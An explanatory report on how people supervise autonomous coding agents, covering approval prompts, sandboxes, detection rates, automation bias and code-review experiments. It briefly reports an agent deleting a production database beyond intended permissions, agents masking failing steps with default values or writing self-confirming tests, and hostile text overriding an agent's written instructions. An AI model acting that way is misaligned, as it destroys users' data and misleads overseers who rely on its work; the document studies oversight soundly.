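# The skills people need to supervise autonomous coding agents

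## What a supervisor approves, and when approval means something

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Devin, is an AI system that plans and carries out software tasks by editing files, running commands and using other tools. The supervisor is the person who directs the agent and answers for what it does. The supervisor describes a task in ordinary language, the agent works out the steps, and at certain points the agent waits for the supervisor's decision. Approval protects code and data only if the supervisor would have refused a bad request, and recognizing one takes knowledge as well as attention.

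### From request to merged code

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to fix a bug that sends some customers the same invoice twice. The shop keeps its code in a repository, a collection of files stored with their history. A program such as Git records that history so that developers can go back to any saved version.

Before the task starts, the developer can set limits, such as a sandbox or a file of written instructions. A sandbox is a closed-off environment from which the agent can reach only chosen folders and, often, no network. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons, and found that such limits differ greatly in how strictly they are enforced. The operating system can enforce a sandbox whatever the agent attempts. A written instruction such as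 "never touch the live database" often works only if the agent's language model follows it, and hostile text that the agent reads during the task can override it.

The agent then reads the code and may present a plan to find where the shop sends invoices, add a check for whether an invoice was already sent, and test the fix. Changing course is easy at this stage. The developer might point out that the shop sends some invoices twice on purpose, after a customer corrects an address. But a plan is general, and "test the fix" doesn't specify which commands the agent will run.

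Once work begins, the agent may stop with a permission prompt, a request to allow one action, such as running a command (a typed instruction to the computer). *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of software practitioners, also counts requests to change files or reach outside resources as permission prompts. The developer can turn on auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking. Between prompts, the developer can interrupt the agent whenever they are watching.

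When the agent has finished, the developer reads the diff, which shows the lines added to and removed from the code. The change usually comes as a pull request, a proposal submitted for review before the change joins the main code. A colleague may examine it (code review), automated tests run, and somebody merges it. All these moments are checkpoints, where work either waits for a person's decision or allows one. They roughly match the control in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and later review that developers described to Dhanorkar and colleagues.

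### Code and actions

A supervisor has to check both the code an agent leaves in the repository and the actions it takes while producing that code. Those actions can have effects that the repository doesn't record.

To test the invoice fix, the agent needs an empty table of invoices. It asks to run this command:

`psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "TRUNCATE TABLE invoices;"`

The program `psql` connects to a database, `TRUNCATE` deletes every row of a table, and `DATABASE_URL` is a setting that holds the database's address. It usually points to a practice copy on the developer's laptop, but yesterday the developer pointed it at the live database to look into a complaint and forgot to change it back. If the developer now approves the command, the shop loses its invoice records.

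The diff afterwards shows six new lines in one file, all correct. The tests pass, and a careful reviewer has good reason to approve the change. The diff doesn't show the missing invoices because it compares only files in the repository, and the invoices were never there. Git can't restore them for the same reason, so the shop needs a backup. The diff can look equally clean after an agent emails customers, copies a password to an outside server or changes a cloud setting. If the sandbox permits such an action, the permission prompt is the last checkpoint before the harm, and under auto-approve there may be no checkpoint.

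In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database (one that a live service depends on). Wang and colleagues trace the loss to sandbox settings that gave the agent write access to live resources during a development task.

The developer cannot tell from the text of the invoice command that it is dangerous here, when it was harmless yesterday morning. To refuse it, the developer must know what `TRUNCATE` does and think to check which database the address points to. Wang and colleagues make the same point with a request to delete all temporary files in a project folder. Whether that is safe depends on how the user has arranged the project, so a list of forbidden commands cannot determine it. The agent in the invoice case had technical permission to reach the live database, although the developer never meant it to. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems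 distinguish what an agent is technically permitted to do from what the user meant to allow, and make clear which actions the user can reverse.

An agent can also run only harmless commands and still produce a faulty fix. Suppose the fix blocks any second invoice to the same customer within a day, including invoices for separate orders. No permission prompt will reveal this, and the tests pass because nobody wrote one for a customer who orders twice in a day. An error like this, which passes all the checks provided, is called a silent defect. Catching it takes a person who reads the diff and knows how the shop does business. That knowledge of the particular problem, or domain expertise, is a separate skill from fluency with commands, and neither is much of a substitute for the other.

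### How products put the question

Wang and colleagues found that, as of April 2026, 16 of the 21 products they studied let users set boundaries on what the agent can reach, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 accepted written policies. None used what they call intent anchoring, in which software compares each action with the user's original request without asking the user anything. These counts show which features companies ship, but not how many bad actions each feature stops, so Wang and colleagues read too much into them when they take the pattern as large-scale validation of human involvement. Even without intent anchoring, people may not answer every prompt. Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents and found, according to a summary by Salerno and colleagues, that some systems offer automated decisions by a language model as the alternative to burdensome manual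 approval.

The survey is more useful as a map of the choices that designers make, because each choice changes what a supervisor has to know.

Most products that ask for approval during the work ask the person to approve single commands or tool calls. Some also ask for approval of a file change, shown as a diff, or of a specific extension of the agent's access. IsolateGPT, a research system, groups related actions into a single decision, which no product in the survey does. Devin asks the person to approve a whole plan and later the pull request.

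An approval may cover one command, every use of a tool, the rest of the session, or all future sessions. "Always allow" is the most common way to reduce prompts, but Wang and colleagues judge it the worst for long-term security, because each click expands what the agent may do and users rarely narrow it again. If a product remembers approvals by program, a developer who permanently allows `psql` for a lookup has also allowed the agent to delete data with it later.

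**When the agent asks.** Some products ask for approval before every action by default. Codex, and Claude Code when it runs in a sandbox, ask only when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary. Anthropic reports that this cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. However, the approach works only if someone has set the boundary correctly. If the live database is inside the sandbox, the agent can run commands on it without asking. RTBAS, a research system, estimates the risk of each action and asks only about the dangerous ones. In its tests, it stopped all targeted attacks with a 2% loss in useful work, but no product in the survey had adopted it.

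Approval prompts vary in how much they show the supervisor. ChatGPT's Actions feature and the default mode of the agent Manus show little more than "Allow this action?". Claude Code shows the raw command, which a technical user can judge but most other people cannot. A few systems add an explanation of the risk, or a summary that expands to show details. The most detailed displays are diffs, shown for file changes, and plans, shown for plan approvals. Commands mostly appear as a single line of text, so supervisors get the least help judging them, even though their effects may never appear in a diff.

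Many approval prompts accept only yes or no, or yes with an option to remember the answer. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the person edit an action before it runs, and Devin accepts comments on a plan. A developer who thinks the command is right but the database is wrong could use either feature to correct the mistake. With a yes-or-no prompt, they can only refuse, and the agent may treat the refusal as a rejection of the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues want tools to remove this confusion.

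### Meaningful and ceremonial approval

An approval is meaningful if the person giving it would probably have refused had the request been bad. It is ceremonial, or rubber-stamping, if the person would have given it either way. The difference lies in what the supervisor would have done with a different request, so nobody can read it off a single click. It takes two rates, measured over many requests:

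- the detection rate *d*, here the share of bad requests that the supervisor refuses;
- the wrongful refusal rate *w*, the share of good requests that the supervisor refuses.

Approval is meaningful only when the supervisor's rate of refusing bad requests, *d*, is well above one half and their rate of refusing good ones, *w*, is far below it. The limit on *w* matters because a supervisor who refuses everything catches every bad request but gets no work done. When *d* equals *w*, the supervisor is as likely to approve a bad request as a good one, so approval is no evidence that a request is good. This is true of someone who always approves, for whom both rates are zero, and of someone who refuses at random.

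Suppose two supervisors review the same 1,000 requests, 20 of which are bad, and each refuses 70. One reads the requests and catches 16 of the bad ones. The other refuses 7% of the requests at random, and so catches an average of 1.4 bad ones.

| | Reads the requests | Refuses at random (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 930 (93%) | 930 (93%) |
| Bad requests refused (*d*) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 1.4 of 20 (7%) |
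| Good requests refused (*w*) | 54 of 980 (5.5%) | 68.6 of 980 (7%) |
| Bad requests approved | 4 | 18.6 |

Both approve 93% of requests, the same share that Salerno and colleagues cite for users of Claude Code, and one of them lets through more than four times as many bad actions as the other. An approval rate alone therefore cannot reveal rubber-stamping. With *b* for the share of requests that are bad,

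approval rate = 1 − [*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *w*].

When 2% of requests are bad (*b* = 2%), a supervisor who approves 93% of all requests could be catching anywhere from none to all of the bad ones. Good requests so outnumber bad ones that the wrongful refusal rate would differ only slightly, from 7.1% if the supervisor catches none to 5.1% if they catch all. A perfect supervisor would approve 98%, so a rise from 93% to 98% could mean that a team's supervisors have become excellent or that they have stopped reading the requests.

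To measure a supervisor's detection rate, somebody has to know which requests were bad, either by planting some or by investigating afterwards. Bad requests are rare, so collecting enough of them takes a long time. Even 16 catches out of 20 leave a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 92% for the true rate. The rate also counts a stray temporary file the same as a lost database, so a supervisor can catch 80% of bad requests and still approve the one that destroys a database. It makes more sense to measure detection for each kind of request than for all requests together.

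### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that address the competence of the people who oversee AI. Its broadest duty, in Article 4, originally required companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, weakened this to a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", on the grounds that the stricter duty did not suit every company and was a particular burden on small ones. Under the new wording, which the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, quotes in full in its *AI literacy* guidance, companies do not have to guarantee a specific level for any individual.

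The AI Act's training duty already applies to AI systems of every risk class. A company whose developers use a coding agent at work must take some steps to train them, because it counts as a "deployer" under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. The duty does not apply to a hobbyist using an agent at home. The Act also leaves out most free and open-source AI systems, unless they are high-risk or fall under its rules on banned practices or transparency.

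The more demanding duties cover only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use such systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Neither article sets a detection rate or any other test of whether oversight works. Neither applies yet. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

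An ordinary coding agent will usually fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. High-risk status depends on what a system is for, and the eight areas in the Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, which include law enforcement, education and employment, do not include writing software. An agent meant for a listed purpose could be high-risk, which is one reason *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) advises providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions. The employment entry could also apply to tools used alongside a coding agent, because it covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, or that allocate tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits (artificialintelligenceact.eu). An employer's software that scored how well each developer supervises an agent, and assigned work accordingly, might therefore count as high-risk even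 where the agent does not.

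## Why supervising is a different skill from doing the work

Psychologists and engineers developed most of the theory of supervising machines by studying process plants and aircraft cockpits, decades before coding agents existed. That theory explains why people who can do a job well may still fail to notice when a machine does it badly. It also predicts which abilities people will need to supervise coding agents.

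### What automation leaves for people to do

Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, and now also has to watch that the automatic system works and take over when it doesn't. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this makes the remaining work harder, because the easy parts of the job had kept the operator prepared for the difficult ones.

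Part of that preparation is learning how the process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute, and existing skills can fade with disuse. Operators also need to know what the process is doing now and what it will do next. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to work this out. An operator who has to step in suddenly must act without that knowledge, much like a developer who returns from lunch to a permission prompt forty steps into a task.

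Watching is also hard. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Plant managers tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" on a coding agent's action takes even less thought.

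An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. A coding agent can similarly hide a fault by substituting a default value to get past a failing step, because the supervisor then sees a program that runs.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice at stepping in. If the same is true of coding agents, supervisors will need more deliberate preparation as the agents improve.

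### Losing track of the work

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this account in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice, and studied what people did after it failed. People with poorer situation awareness, meaning a poorer grasp of what was going on, took longer to decide what to do. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. For example, someone who is given a route can accept it without comparing the options.

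Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divide the problem into detecting that a system has failed and understanding what state it is in. They list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible example of the second problem, because the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. The command to empty the invoice table is dangerous in the same way, because its effect depends on which database is connected.

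If passivity is the cause, a developer who helps shape the agent's plan should judge its later commands better than one who only answers yes or no. Supervisors should also be least prepared when something goes wrong after a long run in which they made no decisions.

### Complacency and automation bias

A supervisor can also understand the work well and still fail to check it. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments and found that complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. When the agent performs well, the supervisor turns to other work, and then checks even less often if nothing bad happens. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that turning to other work is rational when a system is reliable. It becomes a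 problem when a run of good luck leads to what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's output, produces errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a developer doesn't check the database address because the agent didn't mention it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when the agent describes the database as a practice copy and the developer approves with the live address in plain view.

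Experts are also susceptible to automation bias. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence that the bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output, although training reduces parts of it. A company should therefore expect little benefit from just telling its developers to read every prompt carefully. The theory also predicts that developers who run several agents while writing code will catch fewer bad requests than they would in a quiet test with one agent.

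### Why people miss rare faults

People become complacent as they gain experience with a reliable machine. Even without a machine to trust, they miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target, and they missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts.

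Signal detection theory offers two possible explanations. The searchers might have become worse at telling targets from other things (lower sensitivity) or demanded more evidence before reporting a target (a stricter criterion). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the criterion (1.8 standard deviations) but no reliable change in sensitivity. It found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

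A stricter criterion for refusing requests makes sense if a supervisor only wants to be right as often as possible. Suppose that the supervisor's suspicion of good requests follows a bell curve, and that the curve for bad requests lies three standard deviations higher. A supervisor who refuses everything above the midpoint between the curves misses 7% of bad requests and refuses 7% of good ones. If 100 requests in 10,000 are bad, that makes about 7 misses and 661 wrongful refusals. Moving the criterion up by 1.5 standard deviations cuts total mistakes from 668 to 63, but 50 of those are misses, so half of the bad requests get through. If one miss does as much damage as 99 wrongful refusals, the midpoint is the best criterion.

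In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the shift was larger when people received feedback after every decision, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Developers get similar feedback each time an approved command runs without trouble, but it is misleading if the command left a defect that has yet to cause harm.

The effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. That remedy also raised false alarms, so a team that plants bad requests to keep its supervisors alert may see them refuse more good requests as well as catch more bad ones. All this evidence comes from searching pictures, however, and judging a command takes more reasoning, so the size of the effect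 may be different for coding agents.

### What a check is worth

Supervisors also skip checks because checking takes time. Let *p* be the chance that a request is bad, *d* the supervisor's detection rate, *L* the loss if a bad request goes through, and *c* the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A check prevents the share *d* of that loss, so it pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

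Suppose that 1% of requests are bad and that each bad one takes 40 hours to repair. The expected repair time per request is 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes. A supervisor who catches half of the bad requests should spend up to 12 minutes checking each request, and one who catches a tenth should spend only up to 2.4 minutes.

So people who are poor at spotting faults have less reason to look for them, and a supervisor may rubber-stamp requests because they judge their own ability accurately. Requiring that supervisor to spend ten minutes on every request would take more time than it saved. Checking is also less worthwhile when agents are better. If only 0.1% of requests are bad, even the stronger supervisor's limit drops to 1.2 minutes per request.

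The 12 minutes are an upper limit, and the best amount of time may be much less. Suppose the first 2 minutes catch 30% of faults and the next 10 catch another 20%. The first 2 minutes then save 7.2 minutes on average, but the next 10 save only 4.8, so the supervisor should stop after 2.

The formula leaves out wrongful refusals. If the supervisor refuses a share *w* of good requests and each such refusal costs *F*, the check pays only when

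*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w* × *F*.

If *w* is 5% and *F* is 30 minutes, wrongful refusals waste about 1.5 minutes per request. This lowers the weaker supervisor's limit from 2.4 minutes to 0.9.

The formula also leaves out learning. Checking teaches a supervisor about the code and the agent, which raises *d* on later requests. Beginners learn the most this way, even though their checks are the least useful on their own, so a company that applied the formula strictly would keep its beginners from improving.

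An average loss also doesn't show how bad the worst case could be. A 1% chance of losing 40 hours and a 0.01% chance of losing 4,000 hours have the same expected loss, but a small company might not survive losing 4,000 hours. And the person who spends time checking is often not the one who bears the loss. A developer under deadline has to find time for the check, but missing invoices hurt the shop and its customers.

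### The competencies the theory predicts

Both fixing the invoice bug by hand and supervising an agent that fixes it require domain expertise, because a supervisor has to know what correct behaviour would look like. Sterz and colleagues give the example of physicians, who are better able to recognize a system's wrong diagnosis if they have substantial experience of the disease. In the shop, the supervisor has to know that customers sometimes order twice in a day.

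The other competencies matter more when someone else has done the work, and one of them is knowing how agents fail. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists understanding a model's behaviour and typical errors among the skills that oversight increasingly requires. A supervisor who knows that an agent may write tests that only confirm its own assumptions will look for the cases those tests omit. Supervisors probably have to learn this from examples, since Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who see a system's errors during their own training become better at identifying them later.

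Supervisors must also foresee what an action will do in the system's current state. Out-of-the-loop research suggests that this ability is the most at risk when the agent has been working alone. A supervisor who has lost track can recover by asking what the action will change, where, and whether anyone can undo it.

Nobody can follow every decision an agent makes, so a supervisor needs to be able to design a test whose result would be different if the work were faulty. For the invoice fix, the supervisor could place two separate orders from one customer on the same day and count the invoices. This test takes a few minutes and catches a fault that an hour of reading might miss, so it both raises *d* and lowers *c* in the formula.

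Calibration matters because supervisors have to estimate *p* and *d*. Someone who believes they catch half of the faults but catches only a tenth will spend 12 minutes on checks worth 2.4 minutes, and then trust the result too much. Green cites many experiments in which people rejected accurate advice from algorithms and accepted inaccurate advice. A well-calibrated supervisor would know when to pass a request to a colleague.

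The last skill is judging what needs the most attention. Forty 12-minute checks would fill an eight-hour day, so a supervisor who checks a spelling correction as closely as a database command will run out of time for one of them.

We can't tell from these theories how much each competency adds to the detection rate. Measuring that requires experiments in which people check real code and real agents.

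### What skill cannot replace

A supervisor could have all these competencies and still be unable to stop a bad action. Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight by four conditions: causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control (including the ability to stay attentive), and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). They deliberately leave out competence. It makes a person more likely to meet the conditions, but it has no effect if, say, the stop button is broken. The first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility in their account, so a developer who had no way to learn which database the agent was using would not be responsible for the loss of that database.

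Supervisors need some things that skill cannot give them, most obviously time. A developer who has ten seconds per prompt cannot use their ability to devise a good test. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly rather than examining it critically.

Supervisors also need the right information. Gaube and colleagues distinguish whether a clue is available from whether a person can notice and interpret it. Training helps with noticing and interpreting, but a trained supervisor still can't read a database address that the prompt doesn't display unless they have the time and access to look it up. More information isn't always better. Slides hosted by NASA propose transparency as a way to limit the damage when automation fails, but Green cites experiments in which transparency made people worse at detecting a model's errors, and in which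 explanations increased trust in wrong advice. A supervisor probably gains more from one relevant fact, such as "this is the live database", than from a long account of the agent's reasoning.

A supervisor may be able to reject an agent's work but still lack real authority to refuse it. Sterz and colleagues observe that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a bad output stand. They also warn of conflicts between roles, which a developer faces every day if their manager judges them by finished features but they also have to block risky changes.

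### Whether people can oversee machines at all

Green doubts that training and better design can fully solve these problems. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that most evidence shows people failing at the oversight those policies require. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. The promise of human oversight also makes a flawed system look safe to adopt and shifts the blame for its errors onto the person overseeing it. Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that the proposed oversight works, before they use it.

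Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators do catch errors in some settings and researchers know something about when. They describe systems that pass a case to a person only when more than one answer remains plausible, which has improved the combined accuracy of person and system on certain tasks. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for some systems, particularly those with many interacting agents. They propose adding people who study the system's behaviour over weeks and change its design. For coding agents, such people could tighten a sandbox after a near miss, so that the next developer never sees the dangerous prompt. But Gaube and colleagues tried their framework by filling in a template for four fields, including hiring and air traffic control. This exposed unclear responsibilities but did not measure whether anyone caught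 more errors.

Part of Green's argument applies poorly to code. Green holds that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own, which is plausible when a judge has to decide whether a defendant will reoffend and cannot look up the answer. But a developer can often run the program, or print the database address in a few seconds, and checking then takes much less effort than doing the work. The argument still holds for defects that no available test reveals, where the supervisor may have to think through the whole problem again. Green's demand for evidence also applies fully. A company can meet it by giving its supervisors tasks with known faults, under their normal workload, and counting how many faults they catch.

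## Experiments and field studies of reviewing human-written code

Since the 1970s, researchers have counted the faults that reviewers catch in other people's code. Their results apply most directly to the last checkpoint, where somebody reads a finished diff, because a reviewer has to work out what unfamiliar code does and whether it does the right thing, no matter who wrote it. The results apply less well to permission prompts, because the reviewers studied had many minutes for each decision and could see the faulty lines.

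### From inspection meetings to light review

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) set out the procedure for formal code inspection, which comes from IBM. About four people studied a program separately and then met to go through it. One paraphrased the code aloud, covering every branch at least once, while the others looked for errors. A trained moderator recorded each error and later made sure someone had fixed it.

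Fagan wrote that people "have to be taught or prompted to find errors effectively". Inspectors therefore prepared by studying which errors recent inspections had found most often, and which clues usually revealed each kind. Sessions lasted two hours at most, because teams found fewer errors after that. For operating-system code, Fagan suggested preparing at 125 lines an hour and inspecting at 150. At those rates, four people spend about 59 working hours in total on 1,000 lines, not counting time to fix the errors.

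At the insurer Aetna, inspections of one program's design and code found 82% of the errors known by the end of six months' use. Errors still hidden then aren't counted. No similar program was inspected differently for comparison, and Fagan cautioned that such results depend on many factors. The inspectors also had preparation, checklists and a slow pace, so the 82% can't be credited to skill, instructions or the size of the task alone.

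Most companies now use a lighter process, in which one or more colleagues read the diff in a review tool when they have time and type comments next to the lines. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, give one reason for the change, citing an earlier study that found scheduling wasted 20% of the time a traditional inspection took. Light review has no moderator or set pace, so a team that reviews an agent's pull requests this way has no reason to expect Aetna's 82%.

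### What light review finds

Bacchelli and Bird studied lightweight code review at Microsoft in 2013. They watched and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Among both managers and programmers, 44% gave finding defects as their top reason for reviewing code. Yet only 14% of the comments concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as more readable code. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 pointed out logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and 5 concerned security.

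The 14% does not show what share of defects reviewers caught, because nobody knew how many the code contained. The figure could be low because the code had few defects. The interviews are better evidence of a problem. Some developers complained that reviewers comment on formatting because it is easy, and one had often seen reviewers do this while missing security issues. A long list of comments on an agent's pull request is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked whether the code works.

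The developers said their main difficulty was understanding the change, especially why the author had made it. In the survey, programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding. To understand a change, reviewers read the author's description, ran the code or sent emails, and in 20% to 40% of cases they went to talk to the author. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed reviewers whom others had recommended as especially good. These reviewers adapted their reading to the change as they went, which suggests that part of the skill is deciding what to find out next.

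### Telling reviewers what to look for

Reviewers may not look for a fault even when they know enough to recognize it. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 participants, mostly professional software engineers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security flaws. After a database error, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Braz and colleagues randomly assigned participants to different instructions and also gave some a checklist.

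| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password leak | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 items chosen for this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues write that reviewers who received security instructions were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of finding a flaw divided by the chance of missing it). Across both flaws combined, the instruction alone raised the detection rate from 12% to 54%, or about 4.4 times.

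Reviewers were randomly assigned to the groups, so the improvement came from the instruction and is unlikely to reflect a difference in skill. Evidently, many reviewers could recognize the flaws but were looking for something else. The only person who found the leak without being told to look worked at a bank that warns its staff about sensitive data in logs.

An instruction can't supply knowledge the reviewer lacks. Among the instructed reviewers who still missed MD5, the usual explanation was that they didn't know enough about it. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), an earlier experiment by the same research group, found a similar limit with 146 participants. They reviewed either code that let an attacker type database commands into an input field, which is a well-known attack, or code that failed to check a quantity properly, where the danger is harder to see.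 Of all participants, 45% found the flaw they were given. Another 14% found it after being warned that the code contained a vulnerability, or about a quarter of those who had missed it. Of those who never found it, 91% had reviewed the code with the quantity flaw.

These detection figures also leave out false alarms, which the same instruction may increase. An instruction is still easy for a team supervising agents to try, provided that someone can name the type of fault in advance. Telling reviewers to look for security problems would not direct them to an invoice fix that doesn't account for customers who order twice in a day. The experiments were one-off, so they don't show whether an instruction still works after a developer has read it every day for a month.

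The checklists in *Less is More* made no significant difference, even when every item was relevant to the code. Some participants read the list only after finishing the review, or ignored it. *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) tested a stronger form of guidance. The study analysed reviews by 67 professional developers at an outsourcing company in India, most of whom had little or no experience of code review. One group had no help, another had an 18-item checklist, and a third used software that led them through the same items one class and one method at a time.

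All three groups found few of the 22 defects in the three code changes, averaging 7.0% without help, 9.7% with the checklist and 7.3% with the guided version. On the smallest change, the guided group found 20% and the unaided group 7%, but the guided group spent 25 minutes on it, compared with 14 for the unaided group. On the longest change, the guided group did slightly worse than the unaided one. A comparison of the three groups showed no significant difference in detection on any of the changes, although a regression showed a significant advantage for the guided version on the smallest.

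With so few defects found, the experiment could have missed a real benefit. The participants may also have been tired, since 39 of them had already worked more than eight hours that day. Even so, the result suggests that skill is the main constraint. A checklist item about whether a method handles every case helps only a reviewer who can work out what the cases are. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the field, likewise concludes that no review strategy is best everywhere. Giving inexperienced supervisors a checklist for agent-written code may not make them competent.

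### File order

The position of a fault in a diff can also affect whether reviewers find it. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and Bacchelli (2022) reports in slides that reviewers started with the first file shown in more than half of reviews. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 open-source projects and found that files shown later received fewer comments. Later files could contain fewer problems, so the researchers also ran an experiment.

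In one experiment, 106 participants reviewed a change of five short files. The first and last files each contained one defect, and the two files were swapped for about half of the participants. One defect was in a function that calculates discounts. According to a comment in the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code left out level 2. When this file came first, 34 of 56 participants found the defect (61%), compared with 18 of 50 when it came last (36%). The other defect was a missing command that caused the wrong shipping cost. Participants found it 52% of the time when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be chance.

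Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters of them said afterwards that position had not affected whether they found the defects. The two groups were about equally skilled, so the effect comes from how the tool presents the task, and reviewers who don't notice it can't correct for it. The same tools display agents' pull requests, so the result probably applies to reviewing those too. A team could have its tool show the riskiest files first, such as those that handle payments.

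Reviewers can also start with the tests. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which reviewers who read the test code first found more defects in the tests and the same proportion in the main code. Reading the tests first could help when an agent has written tests that only confirm the assumptions in its code.

### How much to review at once

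Many teams limit a review to 200–400 lines. The figure comes from a 2006 study at Cisco by SmartBear, a company that sells code review software. SmartBear's founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, that 50 developers did 2,500 reviews over ten months using the company's own tool. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that defects found per line fell sharply when a review covered more than 200 lines.

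This is weak evidence for a precise limit. The developers were doing ordinary work, so nobody knew how many defects each change contained. Suppose reviewers log two defects in a 100-line change and two in a 500-line change. The rate falls from 20 per thousand lines to 4, but that could be because they missed defects in the longer change or because it was mostly routine code with few defects to find. The AgileConnection article says it leaves out the statistical methods and experimental controls behind its conclusions, and refers readers to SmartBear's book for them. Conley, in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, wrote that the study seemed "a bit like a sales pitch".

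The same study is the source of two other common rules, that reviewers should read no more than about 300 lines an hour and that they should stop after about an hour. A book review in Dr. Dobb's repeats both. Fagan's figures show why a single speed can't suit all code. Inspectors at Aetna covered 539 statements an hour in a business application, more than three times the rate Fagan suggested for operating systems.

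Experiments with known defects support the idea that smaller changes are generally easier to review. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested 50 participants in 2019 for *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. According to *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, they found that participants performed significantly better on small changes than on long, complex ones. But the number of lines is only a rough measure of difficulty. In a study by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues, participants found 12.5% of the defects in a 31-line change, 7.5% in a 490-line change and 2.4% in a 233-line change. The 233-line change was the most complex by a standard count of the possible paths through the code. The three changes contained different defects, so complexity may not fully explain the results. Still, a 200-line limit would have flagged both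 of the larger changes without showing which was harder to review.

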